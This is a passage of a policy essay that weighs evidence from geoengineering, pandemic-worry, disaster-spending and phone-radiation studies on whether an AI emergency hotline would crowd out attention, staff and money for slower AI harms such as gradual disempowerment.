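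Of the people who read about the particles, 42 percent felt more alarmed about climate change and 3 percent felt less alarmed. But people who were no more alarmed also bought more offsets. Merk and colleagues suggest that people bought them to cut emissions so that nobody would need to spray the particles.

*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) describes a game that shows how that motive can work. In each round, three students each had 100 units of game money and could invest it to reduce a coming loss for the whole group. For the first five rounds, students in both versions of the game invested about 48 units. In one version, any player could then also use a free but imperfect form of geoengineering after investing. Average investment in the remaining rounds was 41 units in this version and 33 in the ordinary one.

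Geoengineering gave players a second chance, but it was also a threat, because the highest level any player chose applied to all three and too much was costly. Players could protect themselves from a partner who might choose too much by investing more at the start, which left less for geoengineering to do. So a cheap alternative can strengthen the main effort if people don't trust others to use it well.

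In the largest test, Merk and Wagner (2022) showed advertisements for an American environmental organization to about 340,000 Facebook users. *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement* reports how many users "liked" the organization's page or signed up for its newsletter. In the first of three experiments, presenting solar geoengineering as part of a sensible climate policy made no clear difference to likes. The only clear effects among environmentally minded users came from an advertisement that called solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse against climate action". It attracted more conservatives and fewer liberals than a similar attack on oil companies that didn't mention geoengineering.

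"Little effect" is a fair summary of the results for likes, but not for newsletter sign-ups. Among liberals, 2.06 percent signed up after an advertisement about cutting emissions, compared with 0.89 percent after one that described solar geoengineering and urged them not to let it distract them from cutting emissions. Sign-ups were lower among moderates too. In the third experiment, nearly the same text didn't reduce likes among liberals and increased them among moderates. Most likely, the advertisements differed in how well they held people's attention, but crowding out may also have reduced newsletter sign-ups.

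*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports an experiment designed to avoid several weaknesses of earlier studies. The 2,284 American participants read about three topics, so they couldn't tell that the researchers cared only about climate. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and a third nothing about climate. Participants could then donate money they had earned in the study, click on petitions and state their views on policy.

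Reading about solar geoengineering had no significant effect on any of the five outcomes. For example, 15.4 percent of participants who read about geoengineering donated to a climate charity, compared with 14.3 percent of those who read about cutting emissions. The study was large enough to rule out all but small effects. It excluded a change of more than 0.21 points on a five-point scale in support for a carbon tax, or about 0.16 standard deviations, which is roughly half the average effect in the green-default experiments.

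The most recent of these experiments, run in April 2024 with 2,509 Americans and published in 2025, had a similar result. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and divided participants into four groups. One group read a message about cutting emissions, one read a balanced description of the stratospheric particles, one read both, and one read neither. None of the messages significantly changed average support for eight climate policies, and all the estimated effects were slightly positive. Participants did take in the information. About 70 percent of those who had read about the particles knew that some experts considered them promising, compared with about 20 percent of the rest.

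The description of the particles also made people 0.14 standard deviations less confident that technology could solve the problem without large emission cuts. The description made people slightly more worried about climate change when they read it on its own, but not when they also read the message about cutting emissions. This is some evidence of an alarm effect, although support for policy did not increase significantly.

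### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably that people in the green-default experiments had to decide what to introduce, while people in most of the geoengineering studies read about a technology and then gave their views on something else. Experiment 2 on the carbon tax compares choosing and reading directly. Half of its participants read about the green default and half about the pension default, and only some of each half could then choose the default. Among people who could choose only the tax, support was 45 percent after reading about the green default and 44 percent after reading about the pension default. Reading about the green default did not lower support for the tax by itself; support fell only when people could also choose the default.

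The New Zealand survey and the optimistic description of geoengineering suggest that just reading about a small measure can sometimes weaken support for a larger one. Both made the small measure sound important, so a second difference may be how far people believe it works. Correcting that belief restored support for the carbon tax. In the German study, though, people who thought the particles would be effective bought no fewer offsets than people who hadn't read about them. That comparison rests on a small part of a modest sample, but it suggests that believing a measure works isn't enough by itself to weaken support for others.

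How frightening the measure sounds may explain the rest. Few people fear a renewable electricity plan, but spraying particles into the stratosphere sounds like an act of desperation. Fear seems to have pushed some people towards cutting emissions in the German study and in Cherry and colleagues' game. But the disastrous description that Raimi and colleagues tested lowered support, so fear doesn't reliably prevent crowding out.

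### Which of these a hotline resembles

Most voters will hear about an AI hotline in the news, not choose between it and a law on caseworkers. The geoengineering experiments are therefore a better guide to their reaction than the green default, and those experiments suggest a small effect or none. Geoengineering would also reduce some of the harm that emission cuts are meant to prevent, while a hotline does nothing about slow harms. If balanced information about geoengineering doesn't make people relax about emissions, an accurate description of a hotline should be even less likely to make them relax about losing influence.

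Fear of the particles may have protected support for emission cuts, since people might cut emissions to avoid them. A hotline between Washington and Beijing reminds people that AI could cause a crisis, but the hotline itself isn't frightening, and nobody will demand stricter AI laws to avoid having to use it. An enthusiastic headline could also do more harm than the balanced texts in the later experiments. "AI risk under control", for example, would be close to the description of geoengineering as a major solution.

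Legislators are much more like the green-default participants. They choose among measures, and a hotline is cheap and painless while a law on caseworkers is neither. The alumni experiment suggests that expertise would not stop the hotline from weakening their support for the law. If 55 members of a 100-seat chamber would otherwise have voted for the law, a ten-point fall in support, as in experiment 4, would defeat it.

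The pension result is the main reason to doubt that this would happen. A default reduced support for the carbon tax only when both addressed the same problem. The hotline would therefore probably not weaken support for measures against the gradual loss of human influence among legislators who see that loss and AI emergencies as separate problems, but it may do so among those who see a single problem called "AI". Wlezien's data on defense and social spending left the same question open.

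Lobbyists have an interest in making a small measure and a larger one look like alternatives. In Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024), Gernot Wagner concludes from the Facebook experiments that sensible descriptions of geoengineering have little effect, but says the big question is the role of vested interests. A company that sells software for deciding appeals could point to the hotline and tell legislators that the government is already acting on AI, so the law on caseworkers is unnecessary. Legislators who had never connected the hotline with the law would then weigh one against the other.

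Governments could try to prevent this by presenting the hotline as one part of a larger effort. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) similarly advises campaigners to frame small green actions as steps towards limiting climate change. It would be unwise to rely on this alone, because calling geoengineering an addition to emission cuts instead of a replacement made no consistent difference on Facebook. Experiment 4 gives better support for telling people plainly how little the small measure does, though it is a single result about electricity plans.

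### An experiment on the hotline itself

Researchers could test the hotline directly by combining the best features of these studies. The larger measure would be the law on caseworkers, with its cost to taxpayers stated. Each participant would read one story and then make one decision.

| Group | Story | Measures on offer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | A road-building plan | The law |
| AI risk | The dangers of AI, sudden and slow | The law |
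| Hotline news | The same dangers and the new hotline | The law |
| Hotline choice | The same dangers and the new hotline | The law, the hotline, both or neither |
| Correction | The same, plus a sentence saying that the hotline covers only sudden incidents | The law, the hotline, both or neither |
| Unrelated choice | The same dangers and a new earthquake warning line | The law, the warning line, both or neither |

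If support for the law were lower in the hotline news group than in the AI risk group, hearing about the hotline would be enough to cause crowding out, and the objection would apply to the general public. If support fell only in the hotline choice group, the danger would lie mainly with people who set priorities, such as legislators. If it fell equally in the unrelated choice group, that would mean people don't like approving two things. If support recovered in the correction group, that would show that governments could keep the hotline and fix the announcement.

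The survey should also measure worry about sudden and slow harms separately, and ask how well participants think the hotline protects against each. A high rating for protection against slow harms would be false reassurance. Like Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, the researchers should include other topics to hide the study's purpose and let participants donate real money, in this case to a group working on slow harms.

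If half of the participants supported the law to begin with, such a study would need almost 400 people in each group, or about 2,300 across all groups, to reliably detect a ten-point fall in support. Detecting a five-point fall, which could still decide a close vote, would require about 9,400 in total. Asking the same people again three months later would show whether any effect outlasts the news story. A smaller version with legislative staff would be harder to recruit for, but it would reach people who draft such laws.

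## Competition for attention, staff and money

A law on caseworkers can fail because the people who would have drafted it are busy with other work, even if every legislator supports it and nobody trusts the incident hotline. Suppose a ministry has twelve AI specialists, four of whom study how benefit agencies use AI. Staffing a hotline day and night means covering 168 hours a week, which takes about five people on normal hours, allowing for holidays and illness. If the ministry fills those posts from its own staff, the work on benefit agencies could stop within a week.

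Work on slow harms depends on public worry, on political attention such as hearings and news coverage, and on staff and money. An emergency body could reduce any one of these without affecting the others. Voters may stay worried about AI while newspapers write about something else, and a committee may hold hearings on a problem that no official has time to work on. A survey of public worry can't show whether specialists have been transferred to the emergency body, so claims about each resource need separate evidence.

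### Whether fear of catastrophe displaces other worries

The most direct evidence on worry comes from an older dispute over whether talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Critics have argued that it does, especially since 2023. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

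Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for all three topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, or how much it would matter if it happened. Only the June experiment included all three ratings.

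The table gives the effect of reading about existential threats, compared with reading nothing. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
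| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If reading about existential threats distracted people from immediate harms, the lower three rows should contain negative numbers. The only negative number is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. That fall is some evidence of distraction, but it did not recur in June with a larger sample. The reported P value for June implies that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. In February, people who had read about existential threats also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

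However, Hoes and Gilardi tested messages about catastrophe, not news that an institution exists. In terms of Wlezien's thermostat, their experiments could show whether fear of one AI danger lowers the level of protection people want against another, but not whether a hotline raises the level they think they already have.

The immediate harms were also ones people can already read about in the news, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The gradual loss of human influence is harder to classify, since it might end in catastrophe but lacks the drama of a machine revolt. Even so, a factor analysis, which looks for answers that rise and fall together, separated existential from immediate risks, so people don't seem to treat everything called "AI risk" as one problem. This matters because in the green-default experiments a small measure reduced support for a larger one only when both addressed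 the same problem.

### Worry and attention during COVID-19

Elke Weber, the psychologist who proposed single-action bias, also proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new threat leaves them less worried about old ones. The pandemic was a severe test of whether a new threat would reduce worry about climate change, which is older and slower.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into a strict lockdown (*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, 2021). On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the rating fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. They also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat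 to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent COVID-19.

People talked about climate change much less, however, even though their worry about it barely changed. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 percent in the following months. School strikes, wildfires and a legal commitment to net-zero emissions between the two surveys might have kept worry up. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because hearing about events such as the strikes and fires didn't predict how people's views of climate change had changed.

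Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The tables for an earlier version of the study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, include results from a survey of 5,059 Americans. After adjustment for party, ideology and other characteristics, those more worried about COVID-19 were much more worried about climate change, somewhat more worried about the economy, and no more worried about illegal immigration. Sisco and colleagues also reported that when an individual's worry about COVID-19 rose, that person's worry about climate change tended to rise as well, which suggests that the link is not only due to the same kind of person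 worrying about both.

Some evidence does support the idea of a finite pool of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analysed nearly 24 million tweets and found that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, though the effect weakened in 2021 and 2022. Word counts are a rough guide to what people feel, and the most anxious people may have been tweeting about the virus instead. An experiment by Genschel and colleagues is harder to dismiss. According to *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), it found that Europeans who read messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policy less than those who read only about the climate. The same paper cites studies in which concern about climate change fell during economic recessions. People's capacity for worry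 may therefore be limited, but it seems larger and more flexible than the theory's name suggests.

An AI hotline takes up far less of anyone's day than a pandemic, so if lockdown didn't displace worry about the climate, the hotline is unlikely to displace worry about AI. The weakness in this comparison is that climate change had already had decades of publicity, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it has become a permanent worry for many people. Few people have heard of gradual disempowerment, so most have no worry about it to displace. The danger is that they will never develop one, because people learn about unfamiliar problems from news coverage and conversation, and the pandemic reduced both for climate change.

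### Attention in politics

Ministers and legislators can also run out of attention even when they are as worried as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts those findings with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

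The usual reply is that concern about one AI danger tends to increase concern about others. Someone who learns of one way AI could go wrong has little reason to feel better about the rest, and a politician who starts to take AI seriously will probably read about more than one danger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 fits this view. It followed months of publicity about the risk of human extinction from AI, but it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

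The strongest counterexample is a case where remedies conflict. A government that fears a stolen or runaway model may want to limit advanced AI development to a few closely watched companies and give a security agency the power to shut systems down. People who fear that a small group will use AI to take power, or that citizens will gradually lose their influence, have reason to oppose both steps. Even if everyone involved worries about every danger, progress against one still makes another worse. An emergency body with wide powers over AI systems would raise this problem, but a hotline hardly does, because it only passes on messages.

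Agendas can also conflict because meeting time is limited. At the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in the same week as Biden's order, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered harms to society, such as those to democracy and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with misinformation, discrimination and mass automation. This division of labour is reasonable if those other processes get the time and the ministers they need.

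*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates three claims that supporters of the distraction argument tend to run together: that politicians concentrate on future dangers, that talk of existential risk is the reason, and that this focus takes something away from present harms. The paper finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown. But every kind of attention to AI was growing over those years, so attention to present harms might have grown more without the talk of existential risk.

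### What voters reward

Elections could push politicians to favour emergencies over slow harms even if voters care equally about both. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared two kinds of federal spending in American counties. Relief compensates people after a disaster, for instance farmers who have lost a crop. Preparedness covers flood control, emergency training, hurricane planning and similar work done in advance. Healy and Malhotra used the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 to test whether the president's party did better in a county after the government spent more there. They adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for the national mood in each election.

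Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness appeared to be an excellent investment. A one percent increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms was associated with about a 0.1 percent fall in disaster damage during the next term. Since damage averaged $47 billion a term and preparedness spending only $670 million over two terms, each extra dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage. Flood defenses last longer than four years, so Healy and Malhotra also added up the benefits in later terms. With a 4 percent interest rate and 6 percent annual wear, the benefit shrinks by about a third each term, and the total comes to about $15 per dollar spent.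 These are average returns, and the next project would probably return less, especially if governments had already built the most urgent ones.

Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from collective relief such as clearing debris, and found that only the payments won votes. A hotline makes no such payments and would count as preparedness in their classification, along with contingency plans for earthquakes. The study therefore doesn't support the conclusion that voters will reward an AI emergency body and ignore work on slow harms. If AI policy works the same way, politicians have little electoral reason to build hotlines either. They would have a reason to compensate people after an AI disaster, and that money could come from budgets for both hotlines and slow harms.

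Voters may also want more prevention than their votes suggest. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent the reverse. Hearing arguments for relief reduced support for prevention only modestly. Most Republicans, and most people with little trust in government, also favoured prevention. Survey respondents don't have to pay for the prevention they favour, but ballot measures to fund disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures.

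The two findings are compatible if voters want prevention but don't notice when they get it. Television crews film relief workers after a hurricane but cover a stronger levee for a day at most. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, which would give legislators another reason not to publicize prevention.

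This matters for AI because an emergency body is more visible than most other preparation. A minister with a free afternoon before an election would gain more politically from being photographed at the opening of an incident center than from reading a report on how often caseworkers overrule an AI system, whether or not the minister believes the center has solved anything.

### Where the disaster money went

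Healy and Malhotra also provide actual budgets, which let us check whether emergency spending displaced prevention spending. The table shows federal spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars. The last column includes grants to fire departments, most of which the federal government paid after September 2001 to prepare for terrorism.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness | Preparedness with fire grants |
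|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $1.75 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $3.55 |

Between the 1992 and 2000 elections, relief spending grew almost fivefold and preparedness spending grew too, so relief did not simply grow at the expense of preparedness. Spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell only in the following term, by two-thirds, which Healy and Malhotra attribute to a shift in priorities towards terrorism. Total preparedness spending, including the fire grants, doubled.

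That last term is probably the best precedent for the worry about AI. A new kind of emergency brought in a lot of new money, but the older work still lost some of its funding. Officials had a more urgent subject; they had not concluded that floods were under control. The loss was hidden in the total. Anyone who looks only at the growth of a government's "AI safety" budget could miss a similar loss in work on slow harms.

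### Sahoo's model of lost expertise

A more alarming theory holds that such shifts compound until a government can't reverse them. Subramanyam Sahoo, a researcher with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, set it out in March 2026 in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Sahoo imagines a period when AI systems can do most intellectual work and governments rely on them to decide where resources go.

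In Sahoo's account, news and social media systems favour whatever is most intense, so governments face constant pressure to respond to the latest crisis. They move analysts from prevention to response. An economist who forecasts slow risks keeps having to drop the forecasts and eventually leaves. With fewer people able to question an AI system's recommendations, the government accepts more of them, and the remaining staff get less practice. Each time this happens, it becomes more sensible to rely on AI the next time. Elections and budgets continue, but hardly anyone in government could still make a different decision. Sahoo regards this as the main way gradual disempowerment would happen in government.

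The central equation describes human capacity C, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change what AI systems recommend:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − αU)

D is the share of decisions that the institution leaves to AI, and U is 1 when its people get no practice and 0 when they do. δ and α set the speed of the decline, and Sahoo puts them at 0.08 and 0.09. If AI makes half the decisions and the staff get no practice, capacity (C) falls by 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.09, or 13 percent, a year. A second equation adds feedback by making D rise as C falls, and also as crises attract more attention.

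Sahoo argues that once human expertise falls below some threshold, rebuilding it would cost so much compared with using AI that no government would do it. The simulations reach that point after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 with slower rates of decline and 8 to 12 with faster ones. Ordinary safeguards, such as a formal right to challenge AI decisions, delay it to about 25 years or somewhat longer, and prevention budgets that can't be spent on crises delay it to about 38.

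These dates depend heavily on how much capacity an institution can lose before the point of no return, and Sahoo gives no number for this. At a steady loss of 13 percent a year, an institution would reach that point after about five years if the threshold is half its original capacity, or after about 17 years if it is a tenth.

The decline itself is an assumption. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so C can never rise. Capacity can at best stay level, and otherwise it shrinks until it falls below any given threshold. Sahoo presents it as a sign of robustness that every scenario ends the same way, but the equation almost guarantees that result. If the institution also recruited and trained enough people each year to restore 5 percent of its original capacity, capacity would level off at about 38 percent of its original level. At 13 percent, it would not decline at all. The model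 was supposed to show whether governments would keep recruiting, but it leaves recruitment out.

The equations don't include emergency institutions either. In them, crises affect capacity only by encouraging governments to leave more decisions to AI. The movement of experts from prevention to response, the part relevant to hotlines, appears only in the text.

The evidence for the annual rates is weak as well. Some of it concerns working memory or factory outsourcing rather than ministries. Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* for the claim that unused skills fade by 10 to 20 percent a month.

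Sahoo presents a case study of the US budget to confirm the theory. By Sahoo's classification, inflation-adjusted federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. The paper describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages make sense only as shares of prevention and crisis spending combined. Even then, the figures don't show that crises caused the fall. Congress also fought over deficits and spending caps in those years, and the study doesn't compare the US with a country that avoided the crisis. The figures also don't track where experts went.

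Experts leave jobs where emergencies keep interrupting them, and an office that has lost its last specialist may not know whom to hire next. Sahoo gives a plausible description of how this could happen, but the model doesn't show that it will happen, when it would, or that a hotline would speed it up.

Routine work can also take staff away from emergency preparation, as when the Alaskan oil-spill team was given other duties before the *Exxon Valdez* accident. Whether this happens, or emergencies instead pull other staff from their usual work, depends on how often emergencies occur.

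### Staffing in AI agencies

Governments don't appear to publish figures that divide their AI safety staff or budgets between sudden and slow risks. The split would be hard to make because some work addresses both. For example, testing whether a model deceives its users helps prevent a sudden loss of control, and it also helps find out whether an official can rely on the model for the next ten years.

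Published priorities give a rough idea of how a government divides its attention, staff and money. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government was deliberately narrowing the institute's work to dangers that tend to occur as distinct events. But ministers did this to show that they took national security seriously and welcomed AI investment. They made the change more than a year before Washington and Beijing announced their channel, which shows that a government can turn away from slow harms without a hotline prompting it.

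How much a new emergency body takes from other work will depend mostly on where its staff come from. AI specialists are scarce and companies pay them far more than governments do, so even a body with its own budget may end up recruiting from neighbouring government offices. If the US–China channel does open, the most informative record would show which jobs its staff held before and whether anyone has since filled them.

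## How emergency institutions can raise concern

A new emergency body may take specialists away from work on slow harms, but it may also make more people worry about AI. Swimmers who see a new lifeguard tower, for example, may conclude that the water is more dangerous than they had thought. If people react to an AI hotline in the same way, the objection's third step, in which they become less concerned, is wrong.

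Emergency institutions can raise concern in three ways. People may take the measure itself as a sign that the danger is real, as the swimmers do. The body may publish incidents that the public would otherwise never have heard about. The people who work for the body or depend on it may lobby for stronger action.

### Precautions against mobile-phone radiation

The best experiments on whether precautions make a danger seem real deal with the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts. Research has not established any harm to health below the legal exposure limits. Many governments took or recommended precautions anyway, partly hoping to calm a worried public.

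*The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) tested that hope on 246 mostly young people at the University of Innsbruck. Everyone read that "electrosmog" was under debate and that an international commission considered the existing limits adequate. Some also read about one of three precautions: the commission's advice to keep exposure as low as possible, local demands to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in some places. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how threatened they felt.

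People who read about any of the precautions felt more threatened than those who didn't, although the result for the commission's advice narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect was small. The reported statistics imply that the precautions accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the ratings.

Half the participants also read that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient, and this made no difference. People may have judged the danger more by what authorities were doing than by what scientists thought, although Wiedemann and Schütz suggest that their sentence about scientific doubt was perhaps too weak. In a second experiment, 84 people read about a milder precaution, which was to involve residents in deciding where to put masts. Reading about it did not significantly increase their sense of threat, but it lowered their trust that the authorities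 were protecting public health.

Later studies mostly found effects in the same direction, but weaker. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) reported an experiment with 3,902 students in nine countries. It found only partial support for the idea that precautions raise concern, and none for the idea that they reduce it. *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) combined the available experiments. On average, information about precautions raised perceived risk by 0.16 standard deviations for phones and 0.17 for masts. With an effect of that size, the average person who read about precautions would be more worried than about 56 percent of those who hadn't, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

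One of the larger experiments found that precautionary advice, given without an explanation, did not significantly increase perceived danger. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, divided 1,717 Australians into six groups. One read nothing, one read that the exposure limits were safe, and one read both that and advice such as using a headset. These three groups did not differ significantly in how dangerous they thought phones were. The other three groups read the same advice with an explanation of why the authorities gave it, how well it worked, or both. Explaining how well it worked made people rate phones as more dangerous for anyone who took no precautions.

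Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft suggest some possible reasons why their results differed from earlier ones. Most earlier studies used students, and the effect may not hold for the wider public. Participants in those studies were also asked about phones in general, while participants in this one were asked about the danger during a call.

It is also unclear how much a higher questionnaire rating matters in daily life. In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses* (Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues, 2018), 137 people sat in front of a fake wifi transmitter they believed was on. Those who had read official advice on limiting their exposure did not report more symptoms than those who hadn't.

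### Germany and Greece

Two recent studies compared Germany with Greece. In *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects*, a study of 1,448 people, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025) found that advice on reducing exposure raised only one measure of perceived risk, and only in Germany. The second study, *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026), had 2,169 participants. A third read basic information, a third also read the advice, and a third read the advice plus an explanation of how precaution differs from preventing a known harm. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

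| Group | Worry about the fields | Danger if people take no precautions | Trust in the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic text | 3.31 | 3.90 | 4.44 |
| Basic text and advice | 3.44 | 4.26 | 4.42 |
| Basic text, advice and explanation | 3.61 | 4.34 | 4.37 |
| All Germans | 2.55 | 3.35 | 4.70 |
| All Greeks | 4.30 | 4.92 | 4.14 |

The advice alone did not significantly change worry or trust, but it made phones seem more dangerous for people who take no precautions. Readers could reasonably infer that danger from being advised to take precautions. People who also read the explanation were significantly more worried than those who read only the basic text, perhaps because a longer text made the subject seem more serious.

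Greeks scored 1.75 points higher than Germans on worry, a gap much larger than any effect of the texts and about thirteen times the effect of the advice. Greece has stricter exposure limits than the international recommendations, but these have not been enough to put Greeks at ease. This doesn't show that the limits caused the worry, since governments also tighten limits because people are worried. A country's history with a technology and with its authorities probably matters far more than any one announcement, and the same may be true of AI.

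Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues suggest that the kind of precaution also matters. Many of the earlier texts described measures that authorities take, such as stricter limits, while recent ones gave advice people could follow themselves. Such advice made participants more confident that they could reduce their own exposure. A measure that only officials can use may leave people feeling that their safety depends on others. An AI hotline is such a measure, so it is closer to the precautions in the Innsbruck texts than to advice about headsets. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of precaution in one experiment.

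None of these studies found that hearing about a precaution made people less worried about the danger it addressed. That counts against the objection's third step, at least for AI emergencies. The studies are weaker evidence that a hotline would alarm anyone. Many people rarely think about phone radiation, so learning that officials take it seriously is news to them, but Americans in the autumn of 2026 had already heard a great deal about the dangers of AI when they learned of the channel with China.

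### Protect and Survive

The British government's advice on surviving a nuclear war is a more dramatic case. In the mid-1970s, officials produced *Protect and Survive*, a set of films, radio broadcasts and a booklet that they planned to release only if an attack seemed likely. They sent about 2,000 copies of the booklet to local authorities and senior police officers. *The Times* drew attention to it in January 1980, the BBC showed parts of the leaked films in March, and the government put the booklet on sale for 50 pence in May.

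Readers learned how to turn a room of their house into a shelter where they could live for two weeks, and how to build a smaller refuge inside it, for instance by leaning doors against a wall and piling bags of earth on them. They were also told to store three and a half gallons of drinking water per person, whitewash the windows against the heat of the explosion, and make a toilet from a chair and a bucket. If someone died, the family was to label and cover the body, then bury it if no instructions came within five days. History Today's *How Not to Prepare for Nuclear War* (2020) compares the refuge to a den that children build out of a sofa.

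The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), Britain's main anti-nuclear organization, had argued since its early years that civil defence guidance gave people a false sense of security, according to British Online Archives' *A battleground of facts*. This argument is much like the objection to AI hotlines. A campaign pamphlet from 1980, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, called the new booklet a "mass confidence trick".

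Yet campaigners also sold large numbers of the booklet, because they expected it to discredit the government's policy with anyone who read it. The historian E. P. Thompson replied with a pamphlet, *Protest and Survive*, which gave the movement "considerable impetus", according to civilresistance.info's *Edward P. Thompson*. In October 1980 more than 80,000 people joined a rally under the same slogan, according to CND. The campaigners may have been right about what the government intended, but their tactics worked only if the booklet frightened people more than it reassured them.

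CND reports that its national membership grew from 4,267 in 1979 to 90,000 in 1984, and The Independent puts the 1984 figure above 100,000. Membership was about 9,000 in 1980, 20,000 in 1981 and 50,000 in 1982. This timing only partly supports crediting the booklet for the growth. If the booklet had been the main cause, membership should have grown fastest soon after it went on sale, but membership grew faster two years later.

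People also had more obvious reasons to join. In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Britain and four other European countries, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Margaret Thatcher's government then chose to buy Trident missiles from the United States. The Independent attributes the revival to Trident and the American missiles. A poll in April 1980, reported by the Morning Star, found that over 40 percent thought nuclear war was likely within ten years. The poll came a month before the booklet went on sale, but after the BBC had shown some of the films.

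The protests outside Britain are the best evidence against giving the booklet most of the credit. About three million people protested across Europe in October 1983, and only about 300,000 of them were in London. The missiles would surely have produced a large British movement even without the booklet. The booklet probably gave campaigners some extra recruits and certainly gave them an excellent target.

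An AI hotline would give critics much less to attack than *Protect and Survive* did. That booklet alarmed people because it made them imagine burying a relative in the garden, and because the protection looked so feeble. A telephone line between two governments requires nothing of the public. This was also true of the 1963 hotline, and there is no sign that it calmed or alarmed Americans. An AI emergency measure that involves households, such as advice to keep cash and water in case an AI system disables banks and utilities, would be a closer parallel.

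### Preparations that Japan avoided

Mobile-phone regulators hoped that precautions would calm people, but some of Japan's nuclear officials avoided preparing for accidents because they feared it would alarm the public. According to the Japanese parliament's 2012 inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the Nuclear Safety Commission began in 2006 to bring emergency guidelines into line with international standards, which included zones near each plant that residents would leave immediately in a serious accident. The nuclear regulator, a separate body, objected, partly because the change might make residents anxious, and Japan did not adopt the zones.

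When the Fukushima Daiichi plant lost power in March 2011, the government ordered people within 3 kilometres to leave, then within 10, then within 20, in less than a day. Some families had to move several times. The plant's owner, TEPCO, admitted in 2012 that it had feared stronger measures against severe accidents would worry nearby residents and help the anti-nuclear movement.

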